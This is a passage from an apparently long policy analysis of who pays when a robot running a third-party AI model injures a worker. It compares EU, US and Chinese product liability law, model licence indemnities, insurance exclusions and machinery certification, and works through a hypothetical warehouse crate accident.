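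The integrator is therefore liable whenever the robot was defective, whichever part failed. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, object to this kind of result in other fields, such as finance, because putting the whole burden on one company makes it responsible for things it can neither know about nor control. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while the companies that adapt the models are often smaller and less technically capable. The objection fits the integrator well, but the injured worker knows even less about the model and had no say in choosing it.

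### Updates and learning

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. This made sense for a machine that never changed after the sale. The new directive keeps this defence except for defects in software, updates and connected digital services that the manufacturer still controls. A manufacturer has this control if it supplies an update, allows another company to supply one, or is merely able to send one.

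The model provider sent the overnight update, so it can't argue that the robot was safe in January. The integrator probably can't either, if its contract with the provider allowed such updates. Under European law, the power to change a robot remotely therefore brings liability. A provider that publishes open weights and can't update them avoids some of that liability.

A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to send an update. The directive does not require anyone to provide updates, but a product can be defective because it lacks one it needs to stay safe. Suppose the provider discovers in April that heavy crates slip, corrects the problem for its larger customers and leaves the warehouse on the old version. It would have trouble defending itself over an injury in June. Its position would be much better if it had offered the correction and the warehouse had refused to install it.

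Some updates count as a substantial modification, which legally makes the altered robot a new product. Whether a change is substantial depends first on product safety rules, including the Machinery Regulation's test for machines. Where those rules set no threshold, the European Union applies two conditions. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

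An update that makes the robot better at placing the same crates would probably not count as a substantial modification. One that lets a robot designed for 10-kilogram crates lift 30-kilogram ones beside people probably would, unless the manufacturer had planned for heavier loads. An AI system can also substantially modify a product by continuing to learn, even if nobody decides to change it. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

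Anyone who substantially modifies a robot without the original manufacturer's involvement becomes the manufacturer of the modified robot, and escapes liability only by proving that the harm came from a part the modification did not affect. A warehouse that replaces its robot's model with a rival's risks becoming a manufacturer, which adds a legal cost to the $16,000 to $58,000 estimated earlier for moving a model to a new body. Large warehouse companies can insure against this, but the risk gives small ones another reason to stay with their first supplier.

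A victim normally loses the right to claim ten years after the product reached the market, but a substantial modification, unlike an ordinary update, starts a new ten-year period. A substantial modification may also bring old robots under the new rules. If a robot sold in 2025 gets a substantially different brain in 2027, a victim could argue that the directive covers it, because the altered robot is legally a new product.

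### Manufacturers outside Europe

Many robot bodies come from China and many models from the United States, but the directive usually gives the victim someone to sue in the EU. A company that imports a robot body is liable as if it had made it, and so is any representative the foreign manufacturer has formally appointed. If neither exists, the victim can claim from a company in the EU that stores and ships the product. A distributor becomes liable if it fails to name one of these companies or its own supplier within a month of the victim's request.

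These rules work less well for a model that runs on a server abroad. If the integrator buys access to a server in California directly from the provider, there may be no importer, no appointed representative and nothing to store or ship. The provider is still liable, but the worker might have to win in a German court and then ask an American court to enforce the judgment. Most workers would sue the integrator instead. An integrator that buys the robot's body directly from a Chinese factory is likely to be the body's importer too, so it can't send the worker to anyone else for claims about the body either.

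### Proving that a model was defective

An injured worker who has to explain why a neural network loosened a robot's grip will almost certainly lose. The directive makes the worker's case easier to prove through disclosure of evidence and through presumptions, which let a court treat a fact as proven unless the other side disproves it.

To obtain evidence, the worker must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court then orders the companies being sued to disclose the relevant evidence they hold, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. This could include the camera images from that morning, the records of the update and the provider's tests of both versions of the model. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. It can also require a company to present the material in a form that a person without technical training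 can understand, even if that means writing new documents.

This duty to disclose covers only the companies being sued. National law decides whether anyone else has to hand over documents, so a worker who sues only the integrator may never see the provider's tests and is safer suing both.

The court presumes that the product was defective if a company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctions during normal use. The safety rules can include a requirement that the robot keep logs. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A robot that drops an ordinary crate for no visible reason might qualify, but the companies would argue that the warehouse may have overfilled the crate.

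The European Union helps victims of robot brains most in technically complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the worker only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it likely caused the injury. The text mentions machine learning as one source of such difficulty and doesn't require victims to explain how the AI works. Suppose the robot carried similar crates for five months without dropping one, its model changed overnight, and it dropped a crate the next morning. This is good evidence that a defect was likely, though not proof of one. The companies would then have to show that something else was to blame.

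A provider that withholds its test results can hurt the integrator. A court shouldn't punish an integrator for failing to disclose results it never received. But the missing results make the worker's case harder to prove, which helps the worker obtain a presumption against the integrator. Integrators therefore have a strong reason to demand the results before signing a licence.

Companies can rebut every presumption. They can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the best scientific and technical knowledge available while they controlled the product. The provider's own knowledge is irrelevant. This defence should fail if the new version drops heavy crates in a simple test, because anyone could have run that test.

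### Free models

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If an integrator builds such software into a robot it sells, the integrator, not the software's author, is liable for defects in the software. A university laboratory that posts a robot model online for other researchers would have a good claim to this exemption.

Companies that publish their models will find it harder to rely on the directive's exemption for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive describes such software as having open source code that anyone can use, change and redistribute. Open weights alone may not meet this description, especially if the licence forbids some uses or the company keeps its training code private. Supplying a model free of charge can also be a commercial activity. Nvidia gives away GR00T while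 selling the computers that run it, and Physical Intelligence published π0 while building a business around its newer models. Both have a commercial interest in these releases, but no court appears to have decided whether that interest makes the releases a commercial activity.

A company that asks for recordings in return for a free model has an even weaker claim to the exemption. If the recordings show recognisable workers, they contain personal data. The directive should apply to software that a company supplies in exchange for personal data, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility, which does not include training the next model. Someone who alters a free model and sells the result is also a manufacturer, even if the exemption protects the original author.

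A free model that qualifies for the exemption costs an integrator more than it seems to, because no provider shares the liability. In an earlier example, injury claims of $100,000 each cost an average of $500 a year per robot. If defects in the model cause half of those claims, the free model effectively costs the integrator $250 a year per robot. That is much less than the $6,000 a year by which the best paid model outperformed the free one in the last section's example, so the exemption alone should rarely decide which model a large integrator chooses. A small integrator with one robot has to worry more about a single $100,000 claim than about the average.

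### Twenty-seven national laws

The directive takes effect through national laws, and many governments are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's late-summer survey, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had prepared drafts and seven had taken first steps. The firm found no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

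Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian software developer's guide to the change. The Bundesregierung's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), describes this as Germany's first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989. In Austria, the public consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, and the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

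Delay matters because a directive binds governments rather than companies. If the same robot injures a worker in a country that has not changed its law, the local court must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, but it can't apply the directive itself against the integrator. The worker might lose the case and have to seek compensation from the state for its delay.

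The finished national laws will also differ, although the directive mostly forbids stricter or weaker rules. Finland holds companies liable even for undiscoverable defects, which the directive allows. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers who mainly write for defendants, are more concerned that Finland and Sweden have removed the word "excessive" from the rule for victims who have difficulty proving their case. Victims there might obtain a presumption more easily, and the lawyers expect claimants to take this into account when choosing where to sue. The directive does not clearly permit this change, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to rule on it. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a Brussels business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions. Nobody will know how much evidence "likely"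 requires until courts decide some cases.

### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have applied to claims based on fault, such as negligence, and helped victims obtain evidence and link a company's carelessness to what an AI system did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law.

The proposal came up again in the European Parliament in October 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called its withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, already provides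 a full set of rules.

The division does not follow party lines exactly. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), policy researcher Risto Uuk includes Axel Voss among the members who see gaps in the law. Voss is a German Christian Democrat from the same political group as Kokalari.

The dropped proposal matters less in the crate accident than the debate suggests, because the worker can already claim against the integrator and the model provider without proving fault. Reviving it would help most in cases the product rules don't cover, such as when a warehouse carelessly operates a robot that has no defect, or when a robot destroys only the warehouse's own goods.

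### The component parts doctrine in the United States

The United States has no general federal law of product liability. Each state has its own rules, which its judges have largely developed, so the crate accident could end differently in Michigan and California. Courts in most states agree that the maker of a finished product is liable for defective parts. In 1964 California's Supreme Court decided that Ford could not avoid liability for a car's failed brakes by tracing the defect to a part from another company. An integrator that delivers a working robot is in much the same position as Ford.

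The component parts doctrine limits when a parts supplier is liable. Many states follow the version in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential 1998 summary of American law. Under that version, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm. If the component is sound, its maker is liable only if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

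New Jersey's Supreme Court applied this reasoning in 1996 to the case of a coffee plant worker who was burned when hot water overflowed from a metal tank without safety devices. The company that made the tank to the plant's specifications was not liable, because the tank was harmless until somebody built it into the larger system. Judges worry that component makers would otherwise need experts on every product their customers design.

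For a robot foundation model, much depends on whether the model was defective. To show that it was, the worker usually has to show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable, safer design. The overnight update may make this easier than usual, because the previous version can serve as a comparison. If that version gripped the same heavy crates firmly and did everything else as well as the new one, the provider would find it hard to argue that a safer design was impractical.

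If both versions fail with heavy crates, the provider will say that it sold a sound general model and that the integrator trained it badly. The provider's liability would then depend partly on how closely it took part in the integration. Technical advice about a component does not usually count as substantial participation. A university that publishes a model and never speaks to the integrator faces almost no risk under this part of the rule. A provider that fine-tunes the model for the warehouse, tests it on the customer's robot and later replaces it overnight is much more exposed. American law thus gives model providers a reason to avoid working closely with customers, even though robots often fail without the providers' help.

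The same doctrine protects a body maker whose machine works as specified, but the maker may still have to warn customers. In a 2019 case about sailors and asbestos, the US Supreme Court considered equipment that could not work without a dangerous part from another company. It ruled that the equipment's maker must warn users if it knows, or has reason to know, about the danger and has no reason to think they will recognise it. A robot body can't work without a brain, so the reasoning would fit. But the ruling covers only maritime law, and state courts don't have to follow it.

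### Is a model a product in American law?

Strict product liability applies only to products, and the Restatement defines a product mainly as a tangible thing. If a model is a service or information instead, an injured worker has to prove that the provider was careless.

Courts have long treated software inside a machine as part of the machine. This helps the worker's case against the integrator and the body maker, but it does not settle whether the model provider has sold a product of its own. In 2020 a federal appeals court decided that an algorithm that estimated the risk of releasing a defendant before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. The mother of a murdered man had sued the algorithm's creator after a judge released the alleged killer. The courts considered the algorithm's output closer to information and guidance than to a manufactured object.

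By contrast, in May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let a mother bring product liability claims against Character.AI over the death of her son, who had used its chatbots heavily. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

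Conway's distinction would favour the injured worker. American courts hesitate to treat words, which are mainly what a chatbot produces, as defective goods. But a robot model produces movements, and judges created product liability for harms like a crushed foot. The Michigan ruling on the factory line that killed Wanda Holbrook also treated a control program as a product. But none of these decisions binds courts in other states, and a provider that runs its model on its own servers can still argue that it sells a service.

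### Evidence and foreign companies in American courts

American plaintiffs can demand internal documents before trial, question engineers under oath and use a court order called a subpoena to get records from companies they have not sued. The worker could probably obtain the model provider's tests even in a case against the integrator alone.

Using this evidence is harder. Many courts let a jury infer a defect from an accident that normally happens only when a product is defective, but the plaintiff must first show that other plausible causes are unlikely. An overfilled crate is an obvious one here. Without a presumption like the European one, the worker also has to explain a complicated model, so both sides will usually pay for expert witnesses.

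How much each company pays depends on state law. Suppose the worker has $400,000 of losses and a jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the model provider, 20 percent to the integrator and 20 percent to the warehouse. In a state where each company owes only its own share, the worker can collect $240,000 from the provider and $80,000 from the integrator. Workers' compensation normally prevents the worker from collecting the remaining $80,000 from the warehouse, which is the employer. If the provider goes bankrupt, the worker may end up with only the integrator's $80,000. In a state that makes the companies jointly liable for the whole loss, the integrator might have to pay all $400,000.

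An injured person may also be unable to sue a foreign manufacturer. A British metal-cutting machine severed four of Robert Nicastro's fingers in New Jersey. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled that he could not sue the manufacturer there because it had not directed its business at the state. It had sold its machines in the United States through a separate distributor, which later went bankrupt. A 2021 ruling against Ford made such claims easier where the manufacturer actively serves the state's market. Unlike European law, American law has no general rule that makes importers liable for foreign manufacturers' defective products. States differ on when a seller must pay instead.

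### American bills on AI liability

Two Senate bills introduced in 2025 would move developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue their developers in federal court. It would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to accept lawsuits. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June, would protect developers that publish enough information about their models, but only where professionals such as doctors or lawyers use them, so it would do little for a company whose model controls a robot that moves crates. Neither bill appears to have become law.

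The states have moved a little faster. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the product was sound, that something else caused the injury or that somebody else shared the fault. In the crate accident, the model provider would therefore lose only its weakest argument. A 2025 bill in Rhode Island would have gone much further by making developers of certain large models pay some injured bystanders even if the developers had taken every reasonable precaution.

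In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy. The order can't repeal a state's product liability law. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. So for now, an injured worker must rely mostly on rules that judges wrote for cars, tanks and factory machines.

### China

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, lets someone injured by a defective product claim from either its producer or its seller, without proving that either was careless. The company that pays can recover the money from the other if the other caused the defect. An integrator that sells a finished robot is probably also its producer. A company that puts its own name or trademark on a product counts as a producer too, so a body maker that sells a robot under its brand can't avoid a claim by directing the victim to an unknown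 model supplier.

The worker still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. China's Product Quality Law, first passed in 1993, defines a defect as an unreasonable danger. A product that fails to meet a required national or industry standard for protecting people's safety is also defective. China has no general equivalent of American pre-trial evidence gathering and no presumption like the European one for complicated AI, so the worker would depend more on court-appointed experts and on whatever records the judge orders the companies to produce.

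The model provider's liability is less certain. The law defines products as things processed or manufactured for sale, and it doesn't mention software. In a case that became public in January 2026, a user sued in Hangzhou over a chatbot that had given him false information about a university. The court classified generative AI as a service, so he had to prove fault, and he lost. One of the court's reasons was that written answers are not usually dangerous in themselves. That reason doesn't apply to a model that moves a robot arm, so a court could well decide a robot case differently. The integrator would be liable for the defective robot either way.

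The law has a bigger gap when it comes to updates. A Chinese producer can defend itself by proving that the defect did not exist when it put the product into circulation, and there is no exception for software that a company later changes remotely. The worker could argue that the updated version was a new product, or that the provider was careless to release it untested. The Civil Code requires producers and sellers who discover a defect after the sale to act, for example by warning customers or recalling the product. If they act too slowly and this makes the harm worse, they are liable for the additional harm. A producer that knows about a defect and fails to act may also owe punitive damages if someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health, though two broken bones in a foot might not be serious enough.

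China's many policies on humanoid robots mostly promote the industry or set technical goals. The industry ministry published a development plan for humanoids in 2023 and has set up a committee to write standards for them. Industry groups in Shanghai presented voluntary governance guidelines in 2024, and a Hangzhou regulation to promote AI-driven robots took effect in May 2025. None of these gives an injured person a special right to compensation. The standards could matter most in court, because a humanoid that failed a binding safety standard would be legally defective even if nobody could explain its model.

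### The crate accident in each legal system

| Law | Whom the worker can sue | What the worker has to prove | Who is likely to pay first, after workers' compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, for robots sold from 9 December 2026 | The integrator for any defect, the model provider or body maker for a defect in its own part, and importers of foreign products | Injury, defect and causal link, but only that a defect or link is likely if full proof is excessively difficult | The integrator |
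| United States | The integrator, the maker of a defective part, and the maker of a sound part that helped to integrate it badly | Usually a defect and a causal link, or carelessness if the court treats the model as a service | The integrator, or a richer supplier if the evidence points to it |
| China | The producer or seller of the robot, and possibly the model provider | Injury, defect and causal link, and probably fault if the court treats the model as a service | The integrator, or the body maker if it sold the finished robot under its own brand |

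## Can contracts and insurance move the bill?

The integrator will probably pay the injured worker first, but it may not bear the final cost. It may have a legal claim against the model provider, a contract may require one company to repay another, or an insurer may pay. Most published terms for robot models and software shift the cost toward the customer.

### The terms for robot models

Nvidia (2026), in *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1.7*, presented the April version of its free robot model as ready for the factory floor, with a commercial licence that allows production work in material handling, packaging and inspection. But under that licence, Nvidia's *Open Model License Agreement* (2025), the customer takes the model without any warranty and is solely responsible for deciding whether it suits the job. Nvidia owes the customer no damages unless the law requires them, for example after gross negligence.

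The customer also agrees to indemnify Nvidia against any third party's claim related to the customer's use of the model. The clause has no upper limit and no exception for mistakes in the model. Suppose the crate robot ran on GR00T and the injured worker won $400,000 from Nvidia because the model was defective. Nvidia could demand that sum from the integrator, but the integrator might not have to pay. Delaware law governs the licence, and Delaware courts usually enforce an indemnity for a company's own negligence only if the wording is unmistakable.

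If the warehouse company had downloaded the model itself, the indemnity could undo some of the protection workers' compensation gives American employers. In many states, Nvidia could recover from the company whatever it had to pay the worker.

Nvidia listed two different licences for this version of GR00T. In *License not Apache 2.0 ?*, the user hrayo712 pointed out that the GitHub page listed Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, while the model card listed Nvidia's own. Both licences exclude warranties and damages. But under Apache 2.0, a company that passes the software on owes an indemnity only if it adds its own warranty or similar promise, and only for claims that result from that promise. The difference could be worth $400,000 to the integrator in the crate accident.

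Nvidia's *Open Model Agreement* (2026), a newer licence, keeps the broad indemnity. A company that redistributes a model may also charge customers for a warranty if it protects Nvidia from the resulting claims. An integrator could therefore sell a guaranteed version of a free model, but entirely at its own risk. Nvidia promised a December release of the weights for its next robot model, GR00T 2. It had not announced a licence by mid-November, according to Maldonado (2026), in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*.

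Physical Intelligence publishes the code for its open models under Apache 2.0. It called the release of π0 an experiment, which makes it harder for a customer to argue that the company promised a working product. Customers join the trial of its paid service from a waiting list, and the contract they sign does not appear to be public. Skild AI's contracts with ABB, Universal Robots and MiR do not appear to be public either. Large customers may have negotiated much better terms than those in the free licences.

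Google's terms are more specific about robots. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) warn customers that Google has not tested its robotics models on every machine and offers no warranty of their safety. Customers agree to operate their robots "completely at your own risk" and not to use the models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare, transport or any area where safety procedures are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A robot that carries heavy crates past people could easily fit this description.

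Google's general API terms, which also apply, have long capped what Google owes a customer at the fees paid in the previous six months. An integrator that pays $1,000 a month could recover at most $6,000 from Google after a $400,000 accident. The terms also require business customers to indemnify Google for claims that arise when they break its rules, so an integrator that used the model in a busy aisle could owe Google money.

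Google's marketing may give customers a different impression from the warning in its contract. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* calls the reasoning model the company's safest and reports that it stops a humanoid when a person is nearby. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar feature in an earlier model as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". European Union law requires courts to consider how a company presents its product when deciding how much safety people could expect, so the marketing could count against Google despite that warning.

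Intrinsic, Google's robotics unit, keeps considerable control over its software while leaving its customers with the liability. Under Intrinsic's *Robot Operating Terms of Service*, a company that installs its operating system on robots must test them, train the staff and respond to malfunctions. It must also get its own customers to agree that Intrinsic is not responsible for anyone's claims about the robots. But each robot has to contact Intrinsic at least once a month, and if a customer has not installed a critical update within 15 days, Intrinsic may suspend the software or install the update itself. In Europe, this power would weaken Intrinsic's defence, just as it would weaken the model provider's defence in the crate accident.

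### Body makers' terms, and a few exceptions

Body makers also leave much of the safety work to the customer. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) and its later lease terms make customers in the European Union and the United Kingdom responsible for the safety assessment of the robot's arm. Unitree asks buyers of its humanoids to keep a safe distance and not to make dangerous modifications. It does not appear to have made public how it divides injury costs with business customers or outside model companies.

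Suppliers can accept more responsibility when a customer needs it. Nvidia's standard licence for its car software allows only test drives, but it mentions an explicit warranty that the software complies with automotive safety standards. A car maker could hardly sell a car without that warranty. Since 2023, Microsoft and Google have promised to cover many business customers against copyright claims over their AI models' output. No large model provider appears to have made a comparable public promise about injuries caused by robots.

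### Recourse between the companies

These clauses don't bind the injured worker, who didn't sign them. In the European Union a contract can only change how the companies divide the cost afterwards. If the integrator pays the worker €400,000 because the model was defective, it can try to recover the money from the model provider, and national law determines how much it gets back. A clause that makes the integrator bear every claim could reduce that amount to zero, but the clause might not hold up in court. German courts, for example, review standard terms even between businesses and can strike out a clause that is unreasonably one-sided.

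In the European Union, an integrator can agree in advance not to seek recourse from a small software maker if its software turns out to be defective. To count as small, the maker must have had fewer than 50 staff, and either annual turnover or a balance sheet total of no more than €10 million, when it put the software on the market. A developer with billions from investors but no revenue, as Dina described Physical Intelligence in October, would meet the financial condition, so only the size of its staff could disqualify it. Google's robotics unit could not qualify, because the whole group's staff and finances count.

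The waiver protects the software maker only from claims by the integrator. The worker can still sue the software maker for the full €400,000, and the software maker would then have to seek a contribution from the integrator under national law. The directive does not offer the same waiver to larger model providers, so whether they can get one also depends on national law.

The European Union allows this waiver to encourage innovation, and reasons that the company that sells the finished product is liable for all of it anyway. But the waiver also weakens the software maker's financial incentive to prevent the defect. Whether that makes robots more dangerous depends on what else the two companies can put in their contract.

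### When a contract can replace the law

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that who the law makes liable may matter less than it seems. If people can bargain easily, they will agree to prevent any harm that would cost more than preventing it, whoever is liable.

Suppose a robot has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 million injury, so the expected harm is $2,000 a year. The model provider can halve that chance by spending $500 a year per robot on extra testing. The testing is worth doing because it reduces expected harm by $1,000 a year. If the provider is liable for the full $2 million, it will do the testing without any special agreement.

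If the body maker is liable instead, the provider gains nothing from testing. But the body maker gains $1,000, so it can offer the provider $750 to do the testing, which leaves each $250 better off. Injuries and prevention together cost $1,500 a year whichever company is liable. The licence fee should adjust too, because a provider that bears the injury costs will charge more.

| Model provider's position | What it gains from the effort | What the effort costs it | Does it make the effort? |
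|---|---|---|---|
| Liable and able to pay $2 million | $1,000 | $500 | Yes |
| Liable but able to pay only $400,000 | $200 | $500 | No |
| Not liable | $0 | $500 | No |
| Not liable, but the body maker checks the effort and pays $750 for it | $750 | $500 | Yes |

The arrangement with the body maker works only if the body maker can check that the provider did the extra testing. Otherwise, the provider can keep the $750 and do nothing. Accident figures are little help. With 50 robots, the chance of at least one such injury in a year is about 4.9 percent without the extra testing and 2.5 percent with it, so in most years the body maker will see no accidents either way. It has to check the testing itself, and while it can confirm that the provider ran an agreed set of tests, it is much harder to confirm that the provider looked seriously for failures nobody had thought of.

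Coase's argument depends on the companies negotiating, but a small integrator that downloads a free model can only accept the licence or do without the model. An integrator with a single robot can't offer Nvidia enough money to change its testing. Thousands of them together could, but each would prefer the others to pay.

### Suppliers that can't pay

A provider that can pay only $400,000 treats a $2 million injury as if it cost $400,000. The legal scholar Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause tend to take too little care and have less reason to buy insurance. In the example, the $500 effort is worthwhile to the provider only if it can pay at least $1 million per accident.

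The body maker can still solve the problem by paying the provider to do the testing, as long as it can verify that the testing is done. The provider would need at least $300 more, because lower damages recover only $200 of its $500 cost. If the provider pays its $400,000 and the body maker pays the other $1.6 million, the testing saves the body maker $800 a year, so a payment between $300 and $800 would benefit both. But if the body maker is also short of money, neither has enough reason to pay for the testing, and part of the loss falls on the victim.

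In a 2005 paper, Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier studied who should be liable when a manufacturer's customers injure other people. If customers can pay for the harm and understand the product, making only them liable works well, because they will pay more for a safer product. If all customers are equally short of money, the paper's analysis favours making the manufacturer pay whatever they can't. On this reasoning, a rich warehouse company could pay for the injuries its robots cause, while the model provider would pay whatever a poor company couldn't.

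The argument for making only the customer liable is weak for robot brains, because even a rich warehouse company can't easily tell how often a model will drop a crate. Joint liability in Europe partly addresses this by keeping the model provider liable too, which also gives a rich provider a reason to care whether its customers are insured.

Companies may also deliberately leave dangerous work to firms that can't pay damages. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) studied American industries that exposed workers to cancer-causing substances and estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. The estimate is indirect, and small firms can have other advantages. But a large robot company could try to avoid liability in a similar way, by having a thinly funded subsidiary or a small integrator install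 every robot. Customers can also end up with the bill when a supplier never planned to avoid liability, as happened in the Takata bankruptcy.

### Insurance

An insurer can turn a rare $2 million loss into a regular expense. In the example, full cover has to cost at least $2,000 a year per robot, a tenth of the $20,000 joint profit in the earlier examples, plus the insurer's own costs. If the insurer can verify the extra testing, it can reduce the premium by $1,000, and the provider will spend the $500 on testing. Otherwise, the premium stays the same and the provider has no reason to spend anything. Insurers usually deal with this problem by making the customer pay the first part of each claim.

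A company with only $400,000 to lose has little reason to buy full cover. The insurance would cost at least $2,000 a year, mostly to protect other people, while the company's expected loss without it is $400 a year. So the companies that most need insurance are among the least likely to buy it voluntarily.

Many businesses rely on general liability insurance, which covers injuries to outsiders, including those caused by the company's products. This cover is becoming less certain for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury and property damage, and another applies to separate product liability policies. Verisk defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, and gives text, images and code as examples. An insurer could argue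 that a robot's movement is a response to an instruction, while the policyholder would argue that a physical act, such as dropping a crate, is neither content nor a response in that sense. A body maker should settle with its insurer whether the exclusion applies to its robots before an accident happens.

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that three other insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators to allow exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. One concern is that a single faulty model could cause losses at thousands of customers at once. The $2,000 premium is based on the assumption that accidents are mostly independent, which doesn't hold when an update reaches every robot overnight. A company that could pay for any single accident could still be unable to pay the damages from a faulty update. If an update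 caused 500 injuries of $2 million each, the damages would be $1 billion, as much as Physical Intelligence was trying to raise in October.

Munich Re has sold insurance specifically for AI since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from malfunctioning AI tools in 2025. These policies mainly cover financial losses when a model performs worse than promised, so a robot company has to check whether they also cover injuries, such as a broken foot.

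Large Chinese insurers, including PICC, China Pacific and Ping An, introduced insurance designed for humanoids in 2025. These products can combine cover for damage to the robot with liability for injuries to other people. Prices and limits depend on the robot and its work, and insurers generally quote them individually. Replacing a Unitree G1 costs $16,000, but a person it injures could lose far more. Buyers therefore need to look at the limit for injuries rather than the total sum insured.

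Where insurance is compulsory, the required limits can be low. Florida and Texas require companies that run delivery robots on pavements to have at least $100,000 of liability cover. Florida's minimum applies to all of a company's robots together, not to each one. That $100,000 is enough for many accidents with a small, slow machine, but it covers only a quarter of the $400,000 loss in the crate example. South Korea also requires insurance for certified robots that travel outdoors.

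The EU's new product liability rules don't require companies to buy insurance. Member states may compensate victims when the liable companies are insolvent, preferably without using tax revenue. By December 2030, the European Commission has to report on whether companies can get product liability insurance. If many insurers adopt AI exclusions before then, small integrators could spend several years fully liable for robots they can't fully insure.

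### Strongest, richest or weakest?

A strong bargainer can use its contract to pass the cost to a weaker company, but only as far as the weaker company can pay. Suppose an integrator with $500,000 and no insurance has given a rich model provider an enforceable indemnity, and the model turns out to be defective. If the worker's loss is $400,000, the integrator bears all of it, whichever company the worker sues. If the loss is $2 million and both companies are liable for the whole sum, the integrator loses its $500,000 and the provider bears the other $1.5 million.

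Ordinary injuries will therefore tend to fall on the company with the least bargaining power that can still pay, often the integrator, while very large ones will tend to fall on the richest company that is liable. If the model provider can't cover the claim either, or a court decides it isn't liable, the victim bears the rest. Nvidia and Google are rich and have strong bargaining power, so the indemnities they receive are most useful for moderate claims and could fail on very large ones.

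To limit its losses, an integrator can ask the model provider to carry insurance that also covers the integrator, to remove the indemnity for defects in the model, or to share its test results. A large body maker such as ABB may get all three. A small integrator probably won't, but it can at least buy its own insurance and avoid licences with indemnities that its insurer refuses to cover.

A strong model provider may eventually want to take on the liability itself. If it makes the $500 effort and accepts all injury claims, its cost is $1,500 a year per robot. A customer that would otherwise face $2,000 in expected claims should be willing to pay more than $1,500 to avoid them, so the provider could keep part of the $500 difference. Customers would not have to check the provider's testing, because the provider would lose its own money if the testing was poor. The provider would need enough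 money or insurance to make its promise believable, and some control over where and how customers use the robots.

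## Who must certify a robot whose behaviour comes from another company?

European law requires the manufacturer to certify the robot, whatever the companies agree among themselves about who pays for an injury. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, governs this duty from 20 January 2027. As with a factory cell, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the compliance of the whole machine, including software it did not write.

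The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) justifies this in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. They state that the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail, so it is best placed to assess the product. This is a fair assumption for a conventional robot arm, but an integrator that licenses a robot foundation model knows less than the model provider about why the robot moves as it does.

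### Who counts as the manufacturer

A company is the manufacturer if it makes a machine, or has another company make it, and sells it under its own name. In the crate example, the integrator is still the manufacturer.

A body maker can also become the manufacturer of a robot that it sells without a brain. Under the new regulation, a machine is complete if it lacks only the software for a specific application that its manufacturer foresees. A body maker that sells a robot for moving crates and leaves the customer to download the model has therefore probably sold a complete machine, and its assessment has to cover the model. If it sells a general-purpose body for no particular application, the body is only partly completed machinery, like a factory arm, and the integrator has to certify the finished robot. This gives a body maker that doesn't want to certify another company's model a reason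 to keep its advertised uses vague.

A partly completed robot body comes with assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation. The model provider usually doesn't have to give the integrator either one, because software sold separately falls under the regulation only if it is a safety component.

### When software is a safety component

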